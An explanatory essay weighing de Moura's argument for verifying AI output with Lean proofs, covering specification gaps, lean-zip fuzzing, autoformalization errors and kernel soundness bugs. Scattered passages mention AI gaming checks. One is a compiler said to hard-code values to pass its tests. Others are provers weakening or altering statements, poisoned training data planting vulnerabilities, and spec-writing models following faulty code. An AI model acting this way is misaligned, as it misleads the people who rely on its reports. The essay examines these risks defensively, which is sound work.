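# Criticisms of Leonardo de Moura's case for trusting AI output through formal proof

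## What does de Moura propose, and what does a Lean proof certify?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a precise description of what it must do. Mathematicians use the same methods to check theorems. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant for this work. People, and lately AI systems, write programs, theorems and proofs in it, and a computer checks the proofs. Its creator, Leonardo de Moura, argues that AI-written code and mathematics should come with such proofs, so that people can rely on the work without having to trust the AI. Around 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 already came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean.

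De Moura has a professional interest in the answer. Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, introduced him as a vice president and distinguished scientist at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, and chief architect of the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), the nonprofit that develops Lean. He co-founded the Lean FRO and sits on its board, according to Convergent Research's short biography, *Leonardo de Moura*, and he spent 17 years at Microsoft Research before joining AWS in 2023. AWS is also a large user of Lean. In The Peterman Pod's *Creator of Lean*, a 2026 interview, de Moura said that AWS's compiler for AI accelerator chips has half a million lines of Lean code. When asked in the same interview to compare Lean with its competitors, he began by calling himself "completely biased".

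### The argument of February 2026

De Moura set out his case in the essay *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, published on 28 February 2026. He begins with the volume of AI-written code, which human review is not speeding up to match. Google and Microsoft reported at the time that AI wrote 25–30% of their new code, and AI agents at Anthropic had written a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000. Programmers who find AI code good enough most of the time stop reading it closely, and even close reading can miss serious flaws. Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that exposed the private communications of millions of people, survived two years of code review. De Moura also warns that an attacker who tampers with a model's training data could plant vulnerabilities in whatever the model writes, and could study the tests beforehand to evade them.

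De Moura argues that more tests would not be enough, because a test runs a program on chosen inputs while a proof covers every input. His example is the Anthropic compiler, which he reports hard-codes values to satisfy its test suite. He grants that property-based testing, which generates many inputs and checks a stated property on each, would probably catch that trick. But he claims that a sufficiently adversarial system can overfit any fixed testing strategy, whereas "a proof cannot be gamed".

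That last remark holds only relative to a statement that someone has already specified. In another of de Moura's examples, an AI rewrites an encryption library and leaves in a branch that depends on the secret key, so an eavesdropper can learn about the key by timing the program. The library passes every test. Trying to prove constant-time behaviour would expose the fault, but only if the specification covers timing and the proof language can express it. De Moura lists the ability to express timing among the things a verification platform must provide.

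Proof used to take too much work for engineers to verify everything. De Moura told The Peterman Pod that verifying a program took about ten times as long as writing it, and that every later change to the program meant repairing the proofs too. He now expects AI to write and repair proofs with little effort, and the rest of his argument depends heavily on this. If he is right, the main work left for engineers would be writing the specification, a precise formal description of what a program must do. AI would write the code and a proof that it meets the specification.

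De Moura's favourite shortcut is to use a slow but obviously correct program as the specification, instead of an abstract formula. In *Lean*, the slides for a March 2026 lecture, de Moura (2026) shows a three-line function that applies an operation to every element of a tree. He asked an AI for a version that manages its own list of pending work, and for a proof that it computes the same result. The AI returned 70 lines of code and proof without supervision. Someone who wants to rely on the new version has to understand only the three-line function and the theorem that the two versions compute the same result.

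### How Lean checks a proof

Checking begins with a formal statement, which is the theorem as written in Lean. In Lean's logic, a statement is a type, roughly as "integer" is a type in other programming languages, and a proof is an object of that type. De Moura's slides give a small example, in which a number *n* is odd if *n* = 2*k* + 1 for some *k*. To prove that 3 is odd, one supplies a *k* and evidence that the equation holds. Lean accepts the proof with *k* = 1, because 3 = 2 + 1, and rejects it with *k* = 2, which would require 3 = 5.

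This verdict comes from the kernel, the small part of a proof assistant that checks every proof. The kernel works out the type of the object it receives and compares it with the type the author claims. Proofs of serious theorems are enormously longer than the one about 3, but the kernel checks them in the same way. De Moura says a high-performance kernel is about 5,000 lines of code, and he thinks a user should be able to write one.

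Hardly anyone writes proof objects by hand. People use tactics, which are commands such as "simplify the goal" that build the object for them. An AI can do the same by trial and error, with Lean reporting after each step what remains to be proved. The search doesn't affect the verdict, because the kernel checks only the finished object. According to the technical guide *Type Checking in Lean 4*, the kernel is small and isolated so that users can have elaborate tools for finding proofs without having to trust those tools.

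This is why the AI doesn't have to be reliable. A model that is wrong 99 times in 100 is still useful if the kernel rejects the 99 wrong proofs. It is also why people can accept a proof too long to read. On The Peterman Pod, de Moura described a Lean proof of about a million lines, produced by Boris Alexeev of OpenAI, that disproves a conjecture about unit distances. He estimated that experts working by hand would have needed months for it.

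Lean is unusually open to extension. A file can introduce new notation, declare new axioms (statements that Lean accepts without proof) or leave a gap with the placeholder `sorry`. An AI asked to prove a theorem might therefore change what the statement means, or assume what it has to show. In The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean's developers class unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones and recommend a tool called comparator for both. A person writes the statement in a separate, trusted file with the proof left blank, and the AI submits its solution. Comparator checks that the statement in the solution matches the trusted one, down to every definition it uses, that the proof relies only on permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. In strict mode, it checks the proof with several independently written kernels.

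So nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof, as long as someone other than the AI decided what it had to prove. According to the manual, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one its author intended. De Moura does not dispute this. His slides call the formal statement "the trust anchor", and he thinks humans should read it and confirm its meaning.

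### The lean-zip theorem

The essay's main example is lean-zip, a Lean version of zlib, the C compression library that many systems include. Lean-zip's central theorem is short enough to read piece by piece.

| In Lean | In plain words |
|---|---|
| `(data : ByteArray)` | Take any sequence of bytes, |
| `(level : UInt8)` | and any compression level, given as a number from 0 to 255. |
| `(hsize : data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024)` | Assume that the data is smaller than 1 GiB, or 1,073,741,824 bytes. |
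| `ZlibDecode.decompressSingle (ZlibEncode.compress data level)` | Compress the data at that level, then decompress the result. |
| `= .ok data` | Decompression succeeds and returns exactly the original bytes. |

No test suite could establish this, because there are far too many possible inputs under 1 GiB to test. The theorem also covers less than the phrase "verified compression library" might suggest. It doesn't specify how small the compressed data is, how fast the functions run, or what happens when the decompressor is given a damaged file. Two functions that just copied their input would satisfy an equation of the same form.

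Kim Morrison, a research software engineer at the Lean FRO, ran the project with Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, which had no special training for theorem proving. Claude first wrote a readable Lean implementation of the zlib format, including DEFLATE, the compression algorithm at its core. This version passed zlib's existing test suite. The theorems and their proofs came next, including similar round-trip results for raw DEFLATE and the related gzip format. The fourth step, unfinished in February, was to write a faster version and prove that it matched the first.

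In his essay, de Moura describes minimal human guidance, but in the interview he called the starting prompt very complicated and said that the work succeeded after a week. The machine's work continued long after the essay appeared. CC (2026), in *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software*, counted about 660 sessions with Claude and 653 accepted changes between 19 February and 22 April.

Senjak and Hofmann had built a verified DEFLATE in another proof assistant a decade earlier (*An implementation of Deflate in Coq*, 2016). What surprised de Moura was that an off-the-shelf AI could write the proofs. The evidence for this is good, because the kernel's acceptance of the proofs does not depend on anyone's account of how they were written.

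He also concludes that AI can now convert production software to a verified form, but the theorem concerns only the Lean code. The second step, the test suite, connects that code to the C library, and de Moura says that passing it confirmed that the two behave alike. By his own argument, though, tests only sample. The C library that runs in all those systems is no more proved than it was before. The theorem also doesn't cover the compiler and runtime that the Lean version needs (the runtime is the support code that manages memory and files while a program runs), or the part of lean-zip that reads archive files. To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!'s *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports faults in the runtime and in the archive code.

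The 1 GiB limit looks odd in a theorem about compression, and de Moura explains it as a by-product of how the AI built the proof. The proof used "fuel", a step allowance that a function counts down as it works, which guarantees that the function eventually stops. A fixed allowance is enough only for inputs up to some size, and the AI picked a bound large enough to finish the proof. De Moura thought a human engineer would probably have removed the limit, and predicted that such artifacts would disappear as AI and tools improved. Within months, in June 2026, Lean's developers were showing a form of the theorem in which the caller chooses a maximum output size and the guarantee covers any data that fits within it. This size condition is more sensible, because a program that opens files from strangers needs some defence against small archives that expand enormously.

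In the fourth step, which was also carried out, AI agents repeatedly changed the code to make it faster, keeping a change only if the proof still passed. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, cites a benchmark in which lean-zip compressed 212 MB of test files in 4.57 seconds, against 5.77 seconds for an implementation written in Rust. Other highly optimized libraries were still faster, and lean-zip used more memory.

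### What the platform needs, and what de Moura concedes

De Moura concludes from lean-zip that the obstacle to verified software is now the readiness of the platform that checks AI's work, rather than the ability of AI. He builds such a platform, so he has a stake in this conclusion, but his requirements are specific enough to judge Lean against. The kernel must be small enough for someone to audit completely. Independent checkers, which are separately written kernels in different programming languages, must be able to recheck the same proofs. The platform must be open source, and no single vendor may control it, because a company that sold both the AI and the verification of its output would have a conflict of interest. He also asks for code and proofs in one language, detailed feedback for the AI during proof search, a large library of existing mathematics, and freedom for users to extend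 the system.

Lean meets much of the list. According to the Lean Language Reference, five kernels now come with Lean, including nanoda, written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean itself. The Lean FRO is a nonprofit with 20 engineers, and de Moura says that no single company controls it. He also accepts that something better than Lean may emerge, and writes that the mission would still have succeeded in that case.

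The essay makes other concessions that its critics sometimes overlook. De Moura acknowledges that zlib, a sequential algorithm with a clean published standard, is simpler than a database engine or a distributed system, and that there is a real gap between lean-zip and a fully verified software stack. He also grants that specifications are not always easy to write, though he thinks they are easier to write than the optimized code. In the interview he went further, saying that for Lean itself, apart from the kernel, it is not even clear what the specification would be, because users keep changing what they want from it. He accepts that a specification for a medical device or a voting system encodes values, so somebody has to decide what "correct" means. He thinks writing the specification formally and in public lets other people inspect that choice, though it does not settle what "correct"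 should mean.

The main objections to his proposal are that a proof certifies only what someone formally stated, that translation into formal language can go wrong, that the checker can have bugs, that people may come to rely too heavily on Lean alone, and that formalization can be laborious and fragile.

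## Does a checked proof show what the user wanted?

Suppose someone asks an AI for a sorting program and specifies only that the output must be in increasing order. The AI returns a program that always outputs an empty list. An empty list has no two elements out of order, so the program meets the specification, and Lean's kernel would accept a short proof that it does. The proof is valid, but the user took for granted, and never specified, that the output should contain the same items as the input.

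The fix is to also require that the output be a rearrangement of the input, with the same number of copies of each value. If the specification required only that both lists contain the same values, a program could turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3]. Together with the requirement that the output be in order, the full rule leaves exactly one correct answer for any list of numbers, here [1, 3, 3]. The two requirements still allow a program that takes a year to sort a thousand numbers. And if the items are customer records sorted by surname, they don't determine which of two Smiths comes first.

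This specification problem affects formal verification in any language. Hillel Wayne gives a real example in *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (Computer Things, 2025). Leftpad is a tiny function that adds characters to the left of a text until it reaches a given width. Programmers have written proved versions in several languages, but the Lean version adds three dashes too few when the text is a certain Hebrew letter with its marks, because Unicode stores them as several characters. The proofs guarantee the right length as the language counts it, but users want the right width on screen. Wayne explains that this is hard to prove, since the core Unicode specification has 1,243 pages, and perhaps hard even to express, since alignment can depend on the font.

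De Moura suggests using a slow, simple program as the specification. This helps a good deal with sorting, because it rules out both the empty list and the lost copy. People can also run the slow program and look at what it does. But if a slow leftpad counted characters incorrectly, a fast version proved to match it would do the same. The method also compares only outputs. In de Moura's example of an encryption library that leaks its key through timing, the leaky version and a safe one return the same results, so proving that they agree would not reveal the leak.

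### What fuzzing found in lean-zip

In April 2026 *To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!* tested lean-zip, the compression library with the proved round trip, by fuzzing it, which means running it on huge numbers of generated inputs, many of them malformed, to see whether it breaks. The paper used Claude for the job, and removed the theorems and documentation first so that Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. It also removed the optional links to the original C library. Over about 19 hours Claude ran 16 fuzzers in parallel, which made 105,823,818 runs, along with tools that detect memory errors. Claude also wrote 48 more input files by hand, modelled on known attacks on zlib.

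Claude found no memory errors in lean-zip's Lean code, but the round-trip theorem explains little of that result. The theorem doesn't cover damaged files, and most of the fuzzing targeted the parts that read outside files. Much of the result is probably due to Lean as a programming language, which prevents many memory errors whether or not anyone proves a theorem. Claude's assessment of the code also credited Lean's type system.

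The archive parser, which reads the headers of ZIP files, crashed because it did not check the size of the compressed data given in a header against the size of the file before requesting that much memory. A 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and stop. Nobody had proved anything about this parser, so the crash did not contradict a theorem. A proof that the parser rejects any stated size larger than the file would rule out this crash.

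The more serious fault was in Lean's runtime. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + *n* bytes of memory, but a 64-bit computer does this sum modulo 2⁶⁴. With *n* = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime therefore reserved only 23 bytes, then allowed a read of up to *n* bytes into them, which could overwrite the memory beyond. Another 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the fault, which affected every version of Lean up to that time. No theorem about lean-zip's Lean code could have ruled it out, because the runtime is C++ code in the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for a proof's guarantee to hold. De Moura's essay lists compilers and runtimes among the software he wants people to rebuild with proofs.

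The lean-zip theorem is about the same Lean code that users compile and run. But most software is written in other languages, and to prove something about it in Lean, someone first has to describe it in Lean. That description may differ from the real program. An AI that finds the program too complicated might write a simpler version that leaves out the parts with bugs, then prove that version correct. Or the proof might assume that the program always finishes, in which case it wouldn't rule out that the program hangs. Engineers can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results, but this relies on testing rather than proof.

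### Why weak statements pass

In mathematics, a bad specification is a formal statement that differs from the theorem its author meant. The risk grows when AI also translates the theorem into Lean, which is called autoformalization. In February 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao warned that a subtle error in the statement can let a proof pass "on a technicality", and that the resulting Lean certificate may be worthless.

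Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind Xena, offers a short example. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. A careless Lean version is:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, include zero, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a counterexample. The line still compiles as a statement. People discover the mistake when they try to prove the statement, because a false statement has no proof (unless the checker has a bug, which the next section covers).

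A failed proof attempt can reveal a translation error that makes a theorem false, but not one that makes it too weak. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) uses the theorem that a continuous function *f* on a nonempty compact set *K* reaches a maximum. The correct statement is that there is an *x* in *K* such that *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) for every *y* in *K*. If the translator omits "nonempty", the statement is false for the empty set, and nobody can prove it. If the translator swaps the order and writes that for every *y* there is an *x* with *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*), the statement has a one-line proof for any function, because *x* can always equal *y*.

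Contradictory assumptions have the same effect, since anything follows from a contradiction. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found a case in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems for testing AI provers. An early version of one problem assumed that no number smaller than *N* was a period of a certain sequence, but the definition of "period" made this impossible, so Lean accepted a trivial proof. Other errors come from Lean's arithmetic conventions, under which, on natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0 and dividing by zero gives 0. Across about 10,000 problems in five benchmarks and their variants, the paper's automatic checks found 398 machine-certified defects, including statements with counterexamples or impossible assumptions. Some are the same defect in different copies of a benchmark, so the figure is not an error rate.

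A contradiction can be much harder to find when the assumptions come from published papers. The Lean version of *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), a result in geometry, takes several earlier results as given. The paper warns that its main theorems would hold vacuously if any of those results were false as formalized. An AI agent found wrong claims in two of the sources, but deriving a contradiction from them in Lean would not have been easy.

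De Moura argues that trying to prove something exposes hidden assumptions, because a wrong assumption turns up as a step that nobody can prove. There is good evidence for this. GPT-5.6-Sol formalized almost all of *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) at its author's request. Within a day or so, the work exposed gaps in two of the arguments that several independent AI reviews had missed, and the model repaired them. But Lean also accepted the first complete development when it relied on assumptions that were not in the paper, and only a comparison with the manuscript revealed them. Proof attempts are therefore good at catching statements that are false or lack a necessary assumption, but they don't help catch a requirement that nobody wrote down or an assumption that makes the theorem easier than it should be.

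### What the OpenAI papers contained

Buzzard analyzed OpenAI's October 2026 papers and found that, of the 290 results that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. Buzzard's impression is that the company released the collection while some of the formalizations were unfinished. Paper 194, for instance, is a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls the corollary an impressive achievement in itself. A reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily think the kernel had checked the proof of the conjecture.

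The problem extends beyond OpenAI. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) describes a mathematics challenge in which four entries for one conjecture came with Lean proofs. One was correct and complete, one proved only partial results, and two had major problems and did not formalize the theorem's statement. Comparator does not protect against this mismatch, because it compares the solution with the trusted Lean file, not with the paper.

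An expert can usually spot a missing theorem easily, but this is much harder when the statement depends on definitions that are not yet in Mathlib, Lean's main library of expert-reviewed mathematics. Buzzard mentions a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture that needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement relies on around 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the 26 "sporadic" groups on the list.

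Buzzard thinks the best evidence that this statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. The proof is some evidence, because if one sporadic group had the wrong definition, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But a definition that let in too many groups would make the list longer and the theorem easier to prove, and a successful proof would not reveal that mistake.

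### How often translations go wrong

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, asked AI systems to translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean without proving them. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two AI judges both gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. An agent built on GPT-5.2, with access to Lean and search tools, produced 198 translations that compiled, and the judges accepted 131 of them. Human reviewers checked the other 67 and confirmed errors in 54, so at least 27% of the translations that compiled were wrong.

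De Moura wants a platform to give AI detailed feedback, which had mixed results in the same experiment. The judges accepted 45 of GPT-5.2's translations when it worked without any tools and 127 when it had Lean's error messages. But the number of translations that compiled and that the judges rejected also rose, from 9 to 76. Lean's messages help a model write valid Lean, which it can do by changing the meaning.

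Newer models do far better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each got more than 94% of the statements to compile without using tools. Two AI models reviewed the translations that the judge had rejected and found only four real errors, equal to about 1% of the translations that compiled. The true error rate may be higher, since nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted, and Opus 5.5 helped review its own work. The textbooks may also have been in both models' training data. Even so, the 27% figure is out of date as a criticism of today's best models, at least for textbook mathematics that needs no new definitions.

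Human experts make these mistakes too. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind-led collection of 7,559 Lean statements. People with expertise in Lean and in the subject must review every contribution, but an audit of 100 statements from one of the collection's test sets found 14 that did not match their sources. Seven differed in minor ways and were at least as hard as the originals, four were unprovable, and three were weaker than intended. The project now regularly runs AI provers on its statements, largely because an unexpected proof or disproof often exposes a faulty statement.

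Less evidence exists for program specifications, but it gives reason to worry about letting one AI write both the code and the specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) studied AI models that wrote formal specifications for C programs, not Lean, from a plain-language requirement and an implementation. When the implementation was faulty, the models wrote a specification that was both valid and consistent with the requirement for only about a quarter of the programs. They often followed the faulty code instead of the requirement, and in a smaller number of cases the faulty program then passed verification. De Moura does ask for a specification that defines "correct" independently of the AI that wrote the code. The study suggests that this independence is essential, and that a model should not see the code before it writes the specification.

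### What people still have to read

Defenders of Lean reply that reading a statement is much less work than reading a proof. Miranda (2026) makes this argument in *Asking the Right Question* but concedes that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof. The main theorem of lean-zip fits in a few lines, so reading it is much less work than reading its proof. The difference is smaller when the statement depends on 5,600 lines of definitions.

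It also helps to write the formal statement before anyone has a proof. When Levent Alpöge used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem about polynomials, *Formal Conjectures* already contained a Lean statement of the conjecture. A formal proof against that statement confirmed the result. Because the statement came first, readers didn't have to wonder whether the AI had adjusted it to suit its answer.

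Software rarely has such a ready-made statement, and a program's users may not be able to read one. A commenter on Lobsters, a forum for programmers, described specifications that people had made with AI in TLA+, another formal language, during a discussion of *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* One such specification might define "valid" as "P or Q" and then prove that something with neither P nor Q is not valid, which only repeats the definition. The commenter had seen only people who already knew TLA+ avoid this mistake. This is one person's experience, but it fits the asymmetry described above, since an empty theorem is the easiest kind to prove. De Moura suggests that AI could explain specifications in plain language to people who can't read them, but that explanation would be another translation that no kernel can check.

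De Moura's other answer is that anyone can audit a public specification. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports an error in libcrux, a verified cryptography library that uses the proof language F\* instead of Lean. The library's public specification for ML-KEM, an encryption standard meant to resist quantum computers, described one decompression step wrongly. Symbolic Software was in an open quarrel with Cryspen, the library's maker, and gives only its own side of the quarrel. Still, it could look for such an error because the specification was public. Writing for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) said that developers should explain exactly what they verify, against which specification and under what assumptions. Such explanations would help auditors, but someone would still have to do the audit.

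### Do verified parts make a verified whole?

De Moura claims that proof has a large advantage over testing when engineers combine components. Two components can each pass their own tests and still fail when combined. If each is separately proved correct against "a shared specification", he writes, "the composition is guaranteed correct by construction".

A commenter in the Lobsters discussion objected to this paragraph in particular. The commenter wrote that two pieces of code can each satisfy their own proved properties but interact in a way that violates a property of the whole system. The commenter called this one of the most common ways verified code fails in production, without giving figures, and pointed to the work of Pamela Zave.

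*FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave 1999) collects examples from telephone and email systems. In one, Bob writes to Alice anonymously through a remailer, a service that forwards her replies to his real address. Bob also has an automatic vacation reply. When Alice writes back, the vacation reply goes to her from Bob's real address and reveals who he is, although both features worked as designed.

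If one component guarantees P and another guarantees Q, the combination guarantees both, provided that neither breaks an assumption the other relies on. The system is guaranteed to have some further property R, such as keeping Bob anonymous, only if R follows from P and Q. Here P and Q together guarantee that R fails, so proving both features correct would make the leak certain. None of Zave's examples is a formally verified program, and she was not writing about Lean. Her examples support the commenter's logic, but not the claim about how often this happens.

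Another commenter wondered whether de Moura's "shared specification" meant a global one that every component refers to. If so, his claim is sound, provided that the specification includes R and someone proves that the components' guarantees imply R. Lean can check such a proof. The overflow in Lean's runtime is an example of where this could help. The memory allocator worked only if *n* was at most 2⁶⁴ − 25, and the code that called it never checked this. If a shared specification had contained that limit, programmers would have had to prove that the calling code respected it. Zave's own research also suggests that global rules can help. According to *About Feature Interaction*, a list of her papers, a 2004 article sets out principles for features that change addresses, such as forwarding, and global conventions that let engineers add such features separately.

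But finding R takes work that de Moura's sentence about verifying each piece independently leaves out. Zave notes that telecommunications has few well-established global principles, and that the line between good and bad interactions is often subjective. Suppose Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. If Bob is Alice's secretary, a call for Alice should go on to Carol's phone, because that is where Bob is. If Alice is borrowing Bob's office while he is on vacation, the call should not go to Carol, because in this case she is Bob's secretary and doesn't handle Alice's calls. The forwarding instructions are the same in both cases, so a specification that mentions only those instructions can't give the right answer in both.

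## Can the checker be wrong, and is it risky to depend on Lean alone?

Even a perfect formal statement doesn't help if the kernel accepts an invalid proof of it. A bug that allows this is called a soundness bug. The worst kind lets someone prove `False`, a statement that should have no proof, and from it any other statement.

De Moura answered this worry in his March 2026 essay *Who Watches the Provers?*. He argued that Lean's kernel is small and that several independent checkers can recheck its results. He also said that developers had fixed the known soundness bugs within a day, and that some other checker had caught each one. The last point matters most, because a bug in one checker does little harm if people run a second checker that rejects the proof.

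The second checker helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose, for illustration, that each checker accepts one false proof in 1,000. If their errors are unrelated, both accept only one in a million. But if a tenth of the first checker's errors come from a mistake that the second one shares, both accept about one in 10,000, a hundred times as many. A third checker with the same mistake would hardly improve that figure.

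This calculation also treats false proofs as random accidents. Someone who knows of one flaw in each checker can look for a single false proof that both accept, even if the flaws are unrelated. The protection then depends on how rarely both checkers have an unfixed flaw at the same time.

### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is that you always reach 1 if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, the main external checker. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later, as de Moura recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026).

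Two unrelated bugs were involved. The official kernel left out a check on nested inductive types, which are data types defined using another type that contains them, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. Nanoda made that check but left out a different one. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's current version no longer had it. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warned that the kernel bug could be exploited even against comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for unreviewed AI proofs, and urged users to update nanoda as well.

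Lean4lean, another of the checkers, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for inductive types is a port of the official code. Although it is written in a different programming language, it gave no extra protection against this bug.

The timing of the two bugs is also troubling. Kumar thought it was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO suggested instead that models strong enough to find such bugs had just become available. If he is right, bugs in separately written checkers will tend to be found around the same time, since the same models can search all of them, and writing the checkers separately is not enough to make their failures independent.

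The kernel bug could be reached only through metaprogramming, in which a Lean program builds definitions and sends them straight to the kernel. Some people proposed restricting metaprogramming. De Moura called this misguided, because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly or tamper with memory, and the kernel has to reject bad input wherever it comes from. That seems right, and it means that when the kernel omits a check, only another checker can catch the bad input.

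### The August bugs

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped the Lean FRO search the kernel with an AI specialized in cybersecurity. The search found several more programming mistakes, all of which nanoda caught, and the developers had fixed them by 1 August. A release on 21 August, described in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), fixed two more soundness bugs in the kernel and a memory fault in the runtime beneath it.

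| Fault | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Missing check on nested types (July) | Old version accepted the false proof; current version did not have the bug | Had the same bug |
| Mistakes found with OpenAI's help (by 1 August) | Caught all of them | Not reported |
| Faulty reuse of earlier equality checks (August) | Rejected both false proofs | Not reported |
| Faulty test of whether something is a proposition (August) | Accepted the false proof | Believed unaffected |
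| Overflowing counter in Lean's runtime (August) | Unaffected | Runs on the same runtime |

Selsam, using OpenAI's internal models, reported the equality bug, and an OpenAI agent wrote two false proofs that exploited it. The proposition bug is a bigger problem for de Moura's argument. In July, it took two different bugs to get past both checkers. This time, the Lean Language Reference mentions only the kernel's bug but reports that nanoda accepted the false proof too. The two programs probably shared a mistake, although different people wrote them in different languages. The release notes do not identify who first reported this bug, but Selsam later submitted another exploit for it. The first repair missed a second file that contained the old, faulty test, which the developers corrected in the same release.

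So the March claims hold only in a weaker form. The kernel is small, but it has had serious bugs, and it depends on other code that is not small. The runtime fault could corrupt memory on a machine with at least 18 GB free, and older versions of GMP, the library Lean uses for large numbers, could give wrong results in rare cases. Fuzzing lean-zip had already exposed an overflow in the runtime. Marc Ilunga of the security company Trail of Bits found another fault, in a function that cuts up text. In *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga 2026), he shows Lean 4.33.1 marking a nonsensical proof a few lines long as correct, though he stresses that the kernel's own logic was not at fault.

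Lean's developers fixed the July bug within a day of the report, but the false disproof had been public for three days by then. The release notes for the August bugs don't give reporting times, so they can't show whether those bugs were fixed as quickly. The claim that another checker had caught every bug must now be narrowed to "an up-to-date version of some other checker", and for the proposition bug even that depends on the developers' belief about lean4lean.

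Rechecking proofs with an independent checker catches real errors in the kernel, and some critics have underrated it. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, posted on 30 July, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Over the next three weeks, Nanoda detected several. These may not be quite the cases Paulson had in mind, since people were hunting for bugs and nobody believed the false theorems.

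### Verifying the verifier

De Moura describes the July bug as a mistake in the program, not in Lean's logic. The distinction matters because a contradiction in the logic would affect every correct checker. Outside work supports him. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) points sceptical mathematicians to a 1997 paper in which Benjamin Werner showed how to translate between set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, and a type theory closely related to Lean's. Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture on the densest packing of spheres, finds this reassuring.

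The translation needs set theory with extra axioms, which assert that certain enormous infinite sets exist. Lean's logic is free of contradiction exactly when this extended set theory is. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, proved the stronger result that a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers has a proof in Lean's logic exactly when it has one in the extended set theory. Mathematicians who trust that theory therefore have little reason to distrust Lean's logic, though they still have reason to distrust its code.

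After July the Lean FRO promised more hardening, testing and independent checkers. It added the July exploit to the tests in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site where anyone can submit a checker, and set its online comparator service to run nanoda by default and pick up nanoda's fixes daily. By December the Arena had 36 checkers, according to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026). But more checkers help only where their mistakes differ, and Breitner thinks the real fix is a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness.

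Con-leche, released in October, is such a checker. Claude wrote it in Lean under Breitner's close supervision, together with a proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory. A contradiction has no model, so con-leche can't accept a proof of `False` unless the set theory is inconsistent or something con-leche depends on fails. To guard against failures in Lean's compiler or runtime, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. De Moura argues in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that Lean's compiler or runtime is very unlikely to share a bug with Rust's.

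Relying on the proof that con-leche is sound is circular, since Lean's official kernel checked it. But this circularity could lead con-leche to accept a false theorem only if con-leche had a bug of its own and the official kernel had also accepted a false proof that the bug was absent. Other kernels can recheck that proof too. De Moura says this kind of proof would have exposed the July bug if the one for lean4lean, which did not yet cover inductive types, had been finished.

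The largest trial so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Within a day the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several third-party checkers had accepted it, according to the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The mathematician Andrew Sutherland ran many of the checks separately and reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nanoda took about 28 minutes and that lean4lean accepted all the compiled modules. Sutherland used Lean 4.33.1, which still had the text-cutting fault that Ilunga exploited. Nanoda doesn't run on Lean's runtime, so its agreement is strong evidence that the fault didn't affect the result.

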